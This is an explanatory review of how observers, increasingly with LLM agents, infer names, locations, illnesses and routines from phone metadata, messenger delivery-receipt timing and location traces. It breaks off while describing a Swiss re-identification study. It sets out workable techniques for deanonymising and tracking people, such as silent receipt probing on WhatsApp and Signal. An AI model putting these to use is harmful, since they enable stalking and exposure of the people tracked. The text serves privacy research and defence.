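# How AI Systems Infer Hidden Private Facts from Routine Behavioural Traces

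## Routine traces, kinds of inference, and how success is measured

A behavioural trace is a record that ordinary activity leaves behind, such as a call in a phone company's billing system, a location ping in an app's log, a card payment, or a connection between a laptop and a website. An observer is anyone who can see such a record and tries to learn something from it, usually a fact that the person who left the trace never stated, such as a name, a home address, an illness, a gambling problem or a faith. Advertisers, police forces, intelligence agencies and medical researchers have drawn such inferences for decades, using statistics and careful reading. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have recently made parts of that work much cheaper.

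How much an inference should worry people depends largely on how often it is wrong, which is easy to misjudge from published figures. A system can be right about 95% of a population and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Much of the field's vocabulary exists to prevent this mistake.

### Who holds the traces, and what metadata is

Many organisations besides phone companies hold routine traces. The UK Home Office's *Communications data code of practice* (2025) treats any website owner, and the provider of any app that connects to the internet, as a telecommunications operator whose records the authorities may seek. Its examples include dating sites, online casinos, food delivery services, banks with online banking, taxi firms with an online presence and the companies that connect the SIM cards inside cars. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal data gathered by others, add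 to the number of holders because their customers can buy data about people they have never dealt with.

Software that acts for people now also leaves traces. An LLM agent is a language model that plans steps and uses tools, such as web search, until it reaches a result. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of four such agents, found that the private details a user gives an agent influence which searches it runs and which pages it opens. Someone who sees only those requests can therefore learn something about the private details.

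Metadata is data about an event (its time, place, parties and size) without its content. The Home Office describes it as the "who", "when", "where" and "how" of a communication, as against what somebody said or wrote. For a phone call that means the two numbers, the start time, the duration and the location of the phone. The boundary is less protective than it sounds, because under the UK rules any meaning that arises from the mere fact of a communication does not count as content. Someone who rings a cancer ward three times in a week has told the phone company nothing, and the company holds no content, yet the calls suggest an illness. (Data managers use the same word for a description of a dataset, its format, source and publisher; Young (2025), in *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*, a White House budget office memo, defines it that way.)

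Encryption hides the content of messages but leaves much of the metadata visible. Engineers use the term "side channel" when information leaks through the timing, size or order of encrypted messages.

UK law grades metadata by how intrusive it is. A police inspector can in some circumstances authorise colleagues to obtain "entity data", such as who owns a phone number, but "events data", such as who contacted whom and where the phone was at the time, requires a superintendent's authorisation. According to a 2018 United Nations human rights report, metadata that has been aggregated and analysed can give more insight into a person than the content of their messages. That is plausible for months of records, but less so for a single afternoon's.

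### Three kinds of inference

Re-identification links an unnamed record to a specific named person. For example, a fitness app's data might show an unnamed runner who starts from the same house every morning, and someone could identify the runner by looking up who lives there.

Attribute inference means deducing a lasting fact about someone, such as their religion, income or a diagnosis. A year of weekly gluten-free bread purchases on a loyalty card suggests that someone has coeliac disease, but that person may be the cardholder's daughter rather than the cardholder.

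State inference means deducing a temporary condition, such as being asleep, drunk, depressed or away from home. A phone that stays still with its screen off from midnight to seven suggests that its owner is asleep, but the owner may have gone out and left it at home.

The kind of inference affects how success should be measured. Re-identification may have one right answer among millions, so a random guess is very unlikely to be correct. An attribute often has only a handful of possible values, one of them very common, so always guessing that value can score well. A state changes by the hour or the week, so a researcher needs to know what was true at the moment of the trace, not just what is generally true of the person. One kind of inference can also lead to another. An observer may collect attributes until they fit only one person, then use that person's name to look up more about them.

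### From trace to claim

Most inferences, old and new, go through the same steps. The observer extracts features from the raw trace, forms a hypothesis, and compares it with outside information. The observer then either verifies the hypothesis or, if the evidence is too weak, abstains by naming no one or making no claim. With the runner, the features are a starting point and a usual hour, and the hypothesis is that the runner lives at that house. Outside information shows who lives there. If there are three adults and the evidence doesn't distinguish between them, a careful observer abstains.

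Each of these steps used to have its own bottleneck. Extraction needed data that was already structured. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymised film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb. They could use the ratings directly because each was already a number attached to a title. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) adapted that attack as a baseline and compared an LLM version with it. Their models take ordinary forum posts and produce the summary of interests, jobs and places that an analyst would once have compiled by hand.

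To form a hypothesis about someone's identity, older systems computed similarity scores and returned the single closest candidate. LLM-based systems retrieve a shortlist by similarity of meaning and then reason over it, weighing details that a score would blur together. For hypotheses about attributes and states, older systems usually used a trained classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which patterns go with which outcome. Comparing a hypothesis with outside information was mostly done by people, who had to search, read, and notice, for example, that dates did not fit. An agent with web search can now do this. To verify a match, older systems set a cut-off on the similarity score and gave no answer below it. Lermen and colleagues instead let the model rate its own confidence, or compare proposed matches in pairs to see which is more plausible.

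Lermen and colleagues argue that their models use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the difference is cost, which was between $1 and $4 a profile in their agent experiments. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares an agent with people. Starting from a name and an affiliation, human experts spent about 18 minutes on each target and found 15 facts, all of them correct. An agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, took about five minutes and found 70, of which 92% were correct, leaving roughly five false statements per person. The study used public web pages, not behavioural traces, so the comparison applies to searching and cross-checking but provides little evidence about reading a log.

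Logs are harder for language models because a phone's sensor record is a long run of numbers with few words. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (January 2026) found that LLMs forecasting mental health from smartphone data did worst with no examples and best with the most similar or most recent ones. *OAK-Mind* (November 2026) used several LLM agents to interpret such data with background knowledge. The agents matched or beat trained classifiers without training on labelled cases, so classifiers are becoming optional too, somewhat later than analysts did.

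### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision is the share of an observer's positive claims that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases that the observer finds. Suppose 100 anonymous accounts belong to people in a directory, and an observer names 40 of them, 36 correctly. Precision is 36 out of 40, or 90%, and recall is 36 out of 100, or 36%. The observer abstains on the other 60, which lowers recall but doesn't affect precision. An observer can usually raise precision by naming accounts only when confident, but this lowers recall, so Lermen and colleagues report recall at a fixed precision, such as 90% or 99%.

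Precision also depends on something outside the observer's control: the base rate, which is how common the hidden fact is before anyone examines a trace. Bayes' rule gives the relation. For a system that flags people as having some condition:

P(condition | flag) = P(flag | condition) × P(condition) ÷ [P(flag | condition) × P(condition) + P(flag | no condition) × P(no condition)]

The left side is the precision. P(flag | condition) is the recall, P(condition) is the base rate, and P(flag | no condition) is the false positive rate, the share of unaffected people the system flags.

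Take a condition that affects 1 person in 1,000, and a system with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate:

(0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.0009 ÷ 0.05085 ≈ 0.018

Precision is about 1.8%. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the condition, and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 people who do not have it, which is 4,995. In total it flags 5,085 people, of whom 90 have the condition.

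The flag raises the probability of illness almost eighteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.8%, which might be useful to an advertiser choosing whom to show a leaflet. But an employer or insurer who treated it as a diagnosis would be wrong about 98 of every 100 people flagged. The same system would reach a precision of 82% if one person in five had the condition. At the original base rate, reaching 90% precision would require cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.01% with no loss of recall.

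Re-identification has its own version of the problem, because the person behind a record may not be on the observer's list at all. Lermen and colleagues write the precision as

Precision = π × TPR ÷ [π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR]

where π is the share of anonymous people who really do appear on the list. TPR is the share of those people whom the observer names correctly (the recall), and FMR the share to whom the observer gives a wrong name. FPIR is the share of people missing from the list who get a name anyway. With invented but reasonable values of 50% for TPR and 5% for each kind of error, precision is 91% when everyone is on the list. When only one person in a hundred is, it falls to 9%. Most of the experiments in that paper guarantee a true match for every query, which is the favourable end of the range, although Lermen and colleagues also test what happens when matches are rare.

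### The guess that an inference has to beat

In the earlier example of 100,000 people, the system classifies 94,995 correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Someone who declared everybody healthy without looking at anyone's trace would classify 99,900 correctly. This is a prior-based guess, meaning a guess made from population knowledge alone.

Researchers have surprisingly often failed to check how well a sensitive fact can be guessed without an attack. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, re-tested published methods for extracting such a fact from a machine-learning model trained on the person's record. For race in a census dataset, always guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time, while one published attack was right only 65% of the time. They also guessed race from the person's other known attributes, without access to the model. This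 was right 82% of the time, compared with 83% for the best attack, so almost all of the apparent leak came from ordinary correlation between attributes.

In *A Comparative Study*, one language model that received no examples put every person in the same one of four categories. Its accuracy was 55% because 55% of the cases belonged in that category.

In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed their study to compare inference from traces with guessing without them. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, to fill in 17 attributes of a user from the record of an AI agent's calls to outside tools during one task. The model was right 26.25% of the time with the record and 17.97% of the time with only the list of attributes, so the trace added about eight percentage points. When the model saw only metadata and the order of the calls, its score fell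 to 14.53%, lower than with no record at all, apparently because the thin evidence led it away from safe answers. The rules required an answer for every attribute, whereas a real observer could have abstained, but the result still gives reason to doubt that metadata always reveals more than content.

People whose illness is guessed correctly may not care whether the guess came from a trace or from demographics, and Jayaraman and Evans accept that inference from population patterns can also be a privacy risk. Comparison with the baseline measures only how much the trace itself revealed, which is the only part of the disclosure that withholding the trace can prevent.

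### Where the right answers come from

To score an inference, a researcher needs ground truth, meaning the real answer from an independent source. This is hard to get when the person has kept the answer private. The owner of an anonymous account is not publicly known, and people who hide a drinking problem do not volunteer that information. Researchers have three main ways around this problem, and each distorts the results.

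Consenting volunteers provide real data, but they are rarely typical. Chen and colleagues recruited 30 computer scientists and say they chose them as a worst case because their public record is large and reliable. The success rate for a plumber with a private social media account could be far lower. Human reviewers also checked only the facts that the system had found, which measures precision well but cannot show how much the system missed. In mental health research, labels typically come from questionnaires that volunteers complete themselves, and *OAK-Mind* describes large, good-quality collections of sensor data with such labels as difficult to obtain.

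Using synthetic people solves the labelling problem completely, because the researcher invents the private facts to be inferred. Duan and colleagues created 1,000 users whose mix of ages, countries, religions and other traits follows official statistics, then had language models act out their requests. They concede that matching the demographics does not make the behaviour realistic. Populations written by language models tend to rely on stereotypes and to vary less than real ones. If one model decides how a devout person shops and a similar model later infers devoutness from that shopping, the inference may succeed only because both models share a stereotype, and this is hard to rule out. *PersonaFingerprint (2026)*, which tries to recognise fifteen invented characters from encrypted web traffic, does not claim that its LLM-driven browsing mimics people perfectly. Its characters are told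 to stay coherent and recognisable while varying their routes through a site, but real people browse without such instructions.

To create artificially anonymised profiles, a researcher starts with accounts whose owners have identified themselves, for instance by linking to their LinkedIn page. The researcher removes the name, links and other direct identifiers, then tests whether the system can restore the connection. The researcher knows the correct answers and the writing is real, but people who post under their own names have had no reason to be careful about revealing their identity. A similar method splits one person's account history in two and tests whether the system can match the halves, but these resemble each other more than a professional profile resembles a secret one.

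Lermen and colleagues use both methods and acknowledge that these methods probably overstate recall. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real targets, because a well-calibrated observer has no reason to guess wrongly more often on an average profile. That seems fair, but precision still drops when correct matches become rarer, even if wrong guesses stay as frequent.

### Why harmless pieces become revealing together

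The mosaic effect, as US officials call it, underlies nearly every case. Young defines it in a memo as the risk that a dataset harmless on its own will expose somebody or compromise security when combined with other available information. Lawyers had been making a related argument in American courts for years before the memo.

Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postal code, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of the US population. Thousands of people share each of these facts. But eighty years of birthdays and two sexes give about 58,000 combinations, and a US postal code often has only ten or twenty thousand residents, so most of them have a combination to themselves. Similarly, four points of place and time are enough to single out most phone users. A dataset's uniqueness is the share of people who can be singled out by a given number of known points.

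A person whose combination of details is unique in a dataset can be named only if another source holds the same combination alongside a name, and the dataset's holder cannot control whether such a source exists. Burwell, VanRoekel and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Open Data Policy*, the memo that Young's replaced, that data which identify nobody today can become identifying whenever someone else publishes new information.

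Agents matter here because they can combine details from several sources. Chen and colleagues give the example of a student who posts a conference acceptance email with the name blacked out and mentions food near campus in another post. The platform displays the student's city, which has only one university, and the conference publishes its list of papers, so the student can be identified even though no single source is enough. In their survey, 60 people rated such scenarios and judged combining sources significantly more invasive than inference from a single text.

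Combining traces can improve inference, but adding data can also reduce success. In the experiment by Duan and colleagues, success rose from 26.25% with the record of one task to 32.77% with four linked tasks from different areas of life. But it fell slightly, from 27.71% to 26.25%, when the model saw the tools' answers as well as the agent's requests to them, possibly because the answers are full of hotels and products the user never chose. Combined records can also come from different people. An observer who merges the records of two women with the same name in the same town will wrongly attribute facts about each woman to the other.

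## Call records and message receipts

In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting telephone records in bulk. The programme's defenders replied that it gathered only metadata. Privacy advocates answered that metadata could be very revealing, but neither side had much evidence. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University collected some evidence and published it in 2016 as *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

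### From numbers to names, cities and partners

Volunteers installed an Android app called MetaPhone, which copied the call and text logs on their phones. For each call or text, the app recorded the other party's number, the time, the direction, and the length in seconds or characters, according to Sophos' *Basic phone logs can reveal intimate details, study finds* (2016). The researchers also collected Facebook profile details, including religion, relationship status and current city, to use as ground truth. Akpan (2016) reports in *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata*, written for the American broadcaster PBS, that 823 adults took part. Their logs held 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts, involving 62,229 different numbers.

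The team first had to find out whose numbers these were. Software looked up 30,000 of them, chosen at random, on Facebook and in the business directories Yelp and Google Places, and identified 32%. The share rose to 82% with 70 minutes of Google searches and a $19.95 records service. Akpan attributes that figure to algorithms too, but Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) describes the study's methods as both automated and manual. Nobody could search 30,000 numbers by hand in 70 minutes, so the 82% probably comes from a much smaller sample.

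Business directories also give addresses. People mostly ring dentists and garages near home, so the researchers could infer a home city from the matched numbers and compare it with the one on Facebook. The inference would be wrong for someone who has just moved and still rings their old dentist.

*MetaPhone*, an early blog post by Mutchler and Mayer (2013), describes how they tried to identify volunteers' romantic partners from call and text records. Among volunteers who had a partner, the partner's number was the most called for over 60% and the most texted for over 70%. Akpan gives the final figures as 80% using calls and 76% using texts. The volunteers averaged at least 75 contacts each, so a random pick would be right about 1% of the time.

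Telling whether a volunteer had a partner at all was harder. The researchers trained a classifier that compared each person's calling and texting habits with those of the five most similar volunteers. It could identify more than 80% of the people with partners, but only at a setting that also mislabelled a third of the single people. If 70% of people have a partner, 85% of those labelled as having one at that setting would actually have one, compared with 70% if everyone were given that label. Only about a quarter of the volunteers showed their relationship status to strangers on Facebook, so most had kept it from the general public.

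### A heart monitor, a rifle and three unchecked guesses

In a later *MetaPhone* post, Mutchler (2014) reported on the first 546 volunteers, of whom 57% had at least one call with a health service, 40% with a financial service, 8% with a religious organisation and 7% with a business that sells or repairs guns. (Akpan mistakenly describes the 57% as a share of calls.) Many of the health calls were routine, since 18% of the volunteers had been in touch with a dentist.

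Religion was the only sensitive trait in the post that the researchers could check against Facebook. They assumed that people belonged to the faith whose organisations they called most, and were right for 11 of 15 volunteers, or 73%. With so few people, the true rate could be from under 50% to about 90%. The researchers did not report in the post how many of the 15 shared a faith, so always guessing the most common faith might have done as well.

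The best-known results are five individual cases. One volunteer spoke at length with cardiologists, talked briefly with a medical laboratory, received calls from a pharmacy and called the reporting line for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another made several calls to a shop specialising in AR semiautomatic rifles and spoke at length with customer service at a company that makes them. Mutchler and Mayer confirmed the heart condition and the gun ownership from public sources.

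The researchers chose not to contact the other three people because the matters were so sensitive, so the inferences about them are plausible but unconfirmed. One person had called several neurology practices, a specialist pharmacy and a hotline for a drug that treats only relapsing multiple sclerosis. Carers call such hotlines too, but the calls to neurologists make it more likely that the caller was the patient. Another had contacted a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a head shop (a seller of cannabis accessories) within three weeks. Mutchler told PBS that this pattern suggested someone starting to grow marijuana. The third had a long early-morning call with her sister and called the local Planned Parenthood clinic several times two days later. She made more calls to the clinic after two weeks and a final one a month after that. Nobody knows what these calls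 were about. Many readers will infer a pregnancy and perhaps an abortion, but Planned Parenthood also provides contraception and tests for infections.

Both guesses that the researchers checked were right, but this is weak evidence of precision because they picked striking patterns out of hundreds of logs and could check only those that had left a public record. About 2% of the volunteers, roughly eleven people, had called a cardiology practice, and the post does not give the number who had a heart condition. In a passage of the 2016 paper reprinted by Boing Boing (2016), the researchers call their dataset small and unrepresentative and say future work needs more comprehensive ground truth than Facebook.

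The study used no language model. People did part of the searching and inferred an illness from a list of calls. Agents could now do much of that work more cheaply, but that would not establish why somebody rang a clinic.

### Recognising people by how they call

A call to a cardiologist is revealing only if the observer knows the number is a cardiologist's. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) tested what an observer can still learn without being able to identify any of the numbers. They had 35 weeks of records on 43,606 subscribers of a mobile carrier, with codes in place of names and numbers. Each entry showed the codes of the two parties, the time, whether the contact was a call or a text, who started it and how long a call lasted.

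The observer in the experiment has one recent week of records about a known person and wants to find that person in an older dataset. A match would expose everything the older dataset holds about that person. The two sets of records use different codes for the same people, so the observer has to rely on habits, such as how many people someone calls and how unevenly the calls are spread among them.

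A neural network turns each person's week into a point in an abstract space. Training pulls two weeks of the same person together and pushes other people's weeks away, by minimising a quantity called the triplet loss:

loss = max(0, ‖h − h⁺‖ − ‖h − h⁻‖ + λ)

Here h and h⁺ are the points for two weeks of one person, h⁻ is the point for somebody else's week, and λ is a margin. The loss is zero when h⁻ is at least λ farther from h than h⁺ is. The observer identifies someone by picking the nearest point in the older dataset.

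With only the target's own calls and texts, the method identified the right person 14.7% of the time. When the observer also had the interactions of the target's contacts, as a phone company would, the rate rose to 52.4%, and the right person was among the ten closest matches 77.2% of the time. A random guess would be right once in 43,606 attempts. The best earlier method, which Creţu and colleagues re-ran on the same data, was right 0.3% of the time.

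The method always returns a match, so even at 52.4% it identifies the wrong person nearly half the time. The rates also come from tests in which everyone being searched for was in the dataset, which a real observer could not assume.

The paper also shows that a good score on matching pairs of records can overstate how well a model identifies people. When comparing two weekly records, the model accepts 99% of pairs from the same person and only 5% of pairs from different people. But in a search for one person among 43,606 candidates, that 5% means about 2,180 wrong matches. Creţu and colleagues rightly treat the identification rate as the measure that matters.

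The rate falls slowly as the time between the two datasets grows. It drops from 52.4% with a gap of one week to 24.3% with a gap of 20 weeks, or about one and a half percentage points a week. With the target's own interactions alone, it drops from 14.7% to 5.8%. The rate also dips noticeably in four weeks, all of which contained a national holiday. This suggests the network had learned people's weekly routines, which holidays disrupt.

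The identification rate rose as the observer got more weeks of recent data, reaching 66.0% with sixteen weeks, although most of the gain came in the first eight. Some people were much easier to recognise than others, especially those who called and texted a lot. The approach also worked on Bluetooth records of which phones had been near each other, picking out the right person 26.4% of the time among 587 university students.

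Companies that want to keep old records often replace the names with codes and treat the result as anonymous, which frees them from most data protection rules. Creţu and colleagues argue that such records should still count as personal data under European law, because an observer can link them to a person months later. That argument seems strong even with an identification rate of 24.3%.

### What a delivery receipt gives away

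Someone who wants call records has to get them from a phone, a phone company or whoever has bought or seized them. Encrypted messengers produce a trace that ordinary users can collect about each other. When a message arrives, the recipient's device automatically sends back a delivery receipt, which the sender sees as a second tick. Users can switch off read receipts, which show that somebody has opened a message, but not delivery receipts. The time a receipt takes to come back depends on distance, on the network and on what the phone is doing, so it acts as a side channel. (Timing leaks in the encrypted traffic of chatbots too.)

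In *Hope of Delivery*, Schnitzler, Kohls and colleagues (2022) measured what receipt times reveal about a phone's location. They sent more than 240,000 messages over WhatsApp, Signal and Threema to a handful of phones in Germany, the Netherlands, Greece and the United Arab Emirates. They trained a neural network on the typical delays for known locations, then used it to match new messages to those locations. The method can therefore identify only places that were in its training data.

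For messages from one German phone, Schnitzler and colleagues' method identified the correct country 77% of the time on WhatsApp, with four countries to choose from, and 79% on Signal and 86% on Threema, with three. Results within a single city varied more. The headline figure of over 80% for three places in one city is a best case. On individual German phones, the best results for three places with Wi-Fi ranged from 66% to 78% depending on the app, compared with 33% for random guessing. Some pairs of places were barely distinguishable, with accuracy around 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

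The most useful signal for a stalker may be whether a phone is on Wi-Fi or mobile data, since most people have Wi-Fi at home and at work but not in between. In Germany, the classifier identified the connection type of idle phones correctly between 75% and 95% of the time, and usually at least 90%. Accuracy fell to between 74% and 82% when one of the researchers used a phone normally for a week.

The tests also weighted each alternative equally, although in real life some are more likely than others. An observer who guessed that someone was at home at three in the morning would usually be right without sending any messages.

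In that study, the observer was one of the target's contacts, and the target could see every message arrive. Gegenhuber, Günther and colleagues (2024) showed in *Careless Whisper* that on WhatsApp and Signal, someone who knows only the target's phone number can trigger receipts repeatedly without the target getting any notification. Threema's stricter handling of receipts prevented this.

Each of a person's devices sends its own receipt, so an observer can learn how many devices there are, which are online and often which operating system they run. On an iPhone with WhatsApp, a receipt took about one second to arrive when the screen was on, about two when it was off, and even less time when WhatsApp was open. Tracked over days, these delays could show when someone gets up, sits down at an office computer or spends the evening messaging.

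Gegenhuber and colleagues tested the signals more thoroughly than the conclusions an observer might draw from them. They suggest that a phone that goes silent every night could reveal its owner's sleep schedule, but they list other reasons for silence, including a flight, a lift and a basement with no coverage. They probed only their own accounts. They compared screen-on and screen-off times on four phones, taking at least 300 measurements for each phone in each state. The times differed on all four, but the patterns varied by model, so an observer would have to adjust the method to the target's phone.

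The researchers' one test outside the laboratory followed a colleague, who also co-wrote the paper, on an evening trip to the office. The colleague's desktop computer went offline at 19:28, and the phone switched from Wi-Fi to the mobile network and was back on Wi-Fi at 19:45. A Mac laptop came online soon afterwards. The traces fit the journey well, but the researchers used the colleague's own account of the evening to label them. They did not test whether a stranger would have inferred the same journey from the traces, or how often a stranger would get such inferences wrong.

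The timing leak looks easy to fix. Schnitzler and colleagues found in simulations that randomly delaying receipts by up to six seconds made locations indistinguishable. Few senders would notice such a wait. The researchers reported the problem to all three companies before submitting their paper in May 2022. By October, Threema was considering countermeasures, but Signal and WhatsApp had not acknowledged the report.

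Gegenhuber and colleagues wrote to Meta, which owns WhatsApp, and to Signal about their findings in September 2024. Meta replied that month that it had passed the findings to its developers, and in August 2025 it said again that it had forwarded the report to its engineers. Signal had not replied by then. One leak, which had shown whether a Firefox user was looking at the WhatsApp tab, appeared to be gone by November 2024. The study won a best paper award at a security conference in 2025, according to *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026), which reprints it.

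heise online's *WhatsApp and Signal* reported that tracking software was available and that the weakness still worked on both apps in December 2025. When the outlet asked WhatsApp about a fix, it got an AI-generated reply with no date. Meta has begun to close a related leak that reveals what kind of device a WhatsApp user has, but a researcher told SecurityWeek that iPhones and Android phones were still easy to tell apart.

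Gegenhuber and colleagues wrote that users could do nothing except uninstall the apps. Heise online, however, quotes advice that people can stop others from finding them by phone number and share a username instead. That should protect them from strangers, but probably not from a former partner who already has a chat open with them.

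## Naming the owner of a phone from its location trace

A phone's location trace usually reveals its owner's home address, because the phone spends most nights there. Even if the company that holds the trace knows the phone only by a random code, an observer can find the owner's name in two ways. The first, lookup, is to check a directory to see who lives at that address, which requires precise coordinates and a good directory. The second, matching, is to start with a few places where a particular person has been and search for the one trace that passes through all of them. This works because people's movements differ so much.

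### Looking up the house

In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, Krumm (2007) tried to name 172 drivers from at least two weeks of GPS records each. He believed this was the first experiment of its kind. The drivers were Microsoft employees and adult members of their families, who kept a GPS receiver on the dashboard. Krumm checked his results against the names and home addresses they gave in a survey.

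Krumm tried four rules for finding each driver's home. The best one took the median of the positions where the car made its last stop each day. Half of its estimates fell within 61 metres of the right house. The most sophisticated rule, which learned when people tend to be at home, did worst, with a median error of 2.4 kilometres. Krumm then submitted each estimated position to a free online phone book and took the nearest listing. No rule correctly named more than 9 of the 172 drivers, or about 5%.

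The phone book was the main obstacle. When Krumm looked up the drivers' real addresses, it gave the right name for only 33% of the drivers. It had no entry for 43% and somebody else's name for 11%, and the other 13% lived in buildings with several homes. An observer who knew every address would therefore have named about 57 people. Krumm's method named 9, or about 16% of those 57.

Position errors account for much of the remaining gap. The service that turned coordinates into addresses estimated house numbers from the distance along the street, ignoring gaps in the numbering and differences in plot size. Even when Krumm required only the correct street address, the best rule succeeded for just 22 drivers, or 13%. Some drivers may also have parked away from home, or in garages where GPS does not work.

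The method had no way to withhold doubtful guesses, so an observer without the survey answers could not have told which nine names were right. Krumm pointed out that a more sophisticated attack could estimate how uncertain each guess was. He also expected phone books and address services to improve.

### Four points in a crowd

In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues measured how well matching could work. According to MIT News' *How hard is it to 'de-anonymize' cellphone data?*, they had 15 months of records on 1.5 million phone users in a small European country. The records showed which cell tower each phone had connected to and in which hour, with a random number in place of the owner's name.

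The researchers picked random points from one person's trace and checked whether any other trace contained all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people, and no one required more than eleven. A point means that the person was near a certain tower at some time during a certain hour, so a few social media posts that mention a place could supply all four.

A few points are enough to single out most users because each point rules out nearly everyone else. Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues (2018), in *There goes Wally*, ran a similar test on one day of records from more than 30 million users of a mobile network. A single point, accurate to 200 metres and five minutes, typically matched about one user in 100,000, or some 300 people. Two points matched about one in ten million, or three people. Three points singled out 80% of users, and four singled out 95%.

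An obvious response is to publish less precise data. De Montjoye and colleagues found that this helps less than one might expect, because uniqueness falls slowly as resolution gets coarser. They described the fall with a power function:

ε = α − x^β

Here ε is the share of people the known points single out, and x is the number of hours, or neighbouring towers, that are merged into one. The constants α and β depend on the dataset and on how many points the observer knows.

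For four points, the figures that MIT News gives are enough to work out rough values. At full resolution x is 1, so x^β is also 1, and an ε of 0.95 means that α is 1.95. Merging 15 hours or 15 towers still leaves about half of the people unique. That gives 15^β = 1.45, so β is about 0.14. Now suppose a phone company rounds every time to a block of five hours:

ε = 1.95 − 5^0.14 ≈ 1.95 − 1.25 = 0.70

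Data five times coarser would still single out about 70% of people, and ten-hour blocks would single out about 57%. The curve is fitted only to the range tested and can't hold indefinitely, since it would reach zero at blocks of roughly five days. The exponent β also shrinks as the observer learns more points, so a few extra points can make up for much coarser data.

Coarser times protect people better when all the known points come from the same day. In the data of Pyrgelis and colleagues, four points singled out 95% of people, but only 35% when times were rounded to the hour. A day has only 24 hours, and most people spend many of them at home or at work. Ten points still singled out 81% with the rounded times.

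### Does a bigger crowd help?

Some researchers objected that a dataset of a million people is too small to support many conclusions about a whole country, because a larger population should contain more people with similar movements. Khaled El Emam, a specialist in anonymising data, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million.

In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested that reasoning on three months of phone records from one million people. In a sample of 200,000 people, two points singled out 86%. From this, El Emam's method predicts that the share would fall to 30% among the full million, but it was about 70%. His method assumes that everyone who isn't unique shares their points with exactly one other person, and Farzanehfar and colleagues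 proved that this always produces the lowest possible estimate.

A statistical model extends the analysis to populations of more than a million people. It generates artificial traces from the map of antennas and three patterns in the real data: when people use their phones, how much they use them, and how they divide their time between places. For a population of 60 million, the model estimates that four points from a person's trace would be enough to single out 93% of people.

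The 93% is a model's estimate, not a measurement from a dataset of 60 million people, though later papers often quote it as if it were measured. Farzanehfar and colleagues also calculated a lower limit that doesn't depend on the model. They proved that uniqueness falls ever more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line extended from the slope measured near one million people must underestimate uniqueness in larger datasets. For 60 million people, that line gives a lower limit of 22% with four points and 87% with five. The proof assumes that people move independently of one another, which is untrue of couples and colleagues but probably matters little at this scale.

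The gap between 22% and 93% is wide. When the researchers varied the model's inputs for a dataset of 20 million, the share ranged from 43% to 100%, with an average of 88%. Even so, El Emam's 1% looks far too low. The one-day result from more than 30 million real users also suggests that being one of many users gives a person little anonymity.

### Why a unique trace still has no name

All these experiments take the known points from the trace itself. Kondor, Hashemian and colleagues (2017), in *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets*, point out that this guarantees a match, whereas someone comparing two separate datasets may not find one. Two sources also rarely agree exactly on time and place, and a search that allows for these differences lets in false matches. Kondor and colleagues compared millions of phone traces with millions of public transport records from Singapore.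 Without ground truth, they could only estimate how many people it was possible to match.

A real observer, such as a friend, colleague or former partner, is unlikely to know four random points but knows where the person lives and works. Philippe Golle and Kurt Partridge found that home and work "even at a coarse resolution, are often sufficient to uniquely identify a person", as The Register (2009) reported. The two locations single out about half of the US population if an observer knows them to the census block, which is often a single city block.

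An observer can name the owner of a unique location trace only if another source links the places in it to a person. The number of unique traces is therefore an upper limit on how many people an observer could name by matching.

### An AI agent looks up 43 people

Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, returned to lookup, using an LLM agent instead of Krumm's phone book. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to the use of their real home and work addresses, and simulated three weeks of phone locations for each person. Each simulated phone is at home overnight and at work during the day, with occasional stops at invented leisure spots. The researchers had examined a real data broker's file, without identifying anyone in it, and they copied its flaws into the simulated data, including gaps, position errors and out-of-order timestamps.

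The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, in the company's Claude Code tool. It was given only the location trace, but it could search and read the public web. The researchers ruled out fake profiles and any other deception.

A coordinating program takes each trace through seven stages. It first checks that the data are usable, then finds the likely home and workplace from where the phone was at different times of day. The third stage turns these positions into addresses, keeps alternatives where the evidence conflicts, and lists possible employers. The fourth looks up the home in a Swiss federal register of buildings. In the fifth, the agent searches directories and public registers for people who fit both the home and the workplace. The sixth looks for independent confirmation of the best candidate, and the last weighs all the evidence and gives a verdict.

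Between stages, the agent must meet a standard of evidence or stop. If the home address is too uncertain, it does not look for names. A single-family house allows a full identification. In a small building with several flats, the agent can normally identify only the household, and a large block can end the search. A candidate with no other supporting evidence does not reach the final stage. Later stages may add to earlier findings but cannot change them, so the agent cannot move the address to fit a person it has already found. Thees and colleagues adjusted the instructions and thresholds on six other traces, then kept them unchanged for the 43.

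To score the results, the researchers searched the web themselves. They judged that a searcher could name 25 of the 43 people, could narrow 2 more down to a household, and could not identify the other 16.

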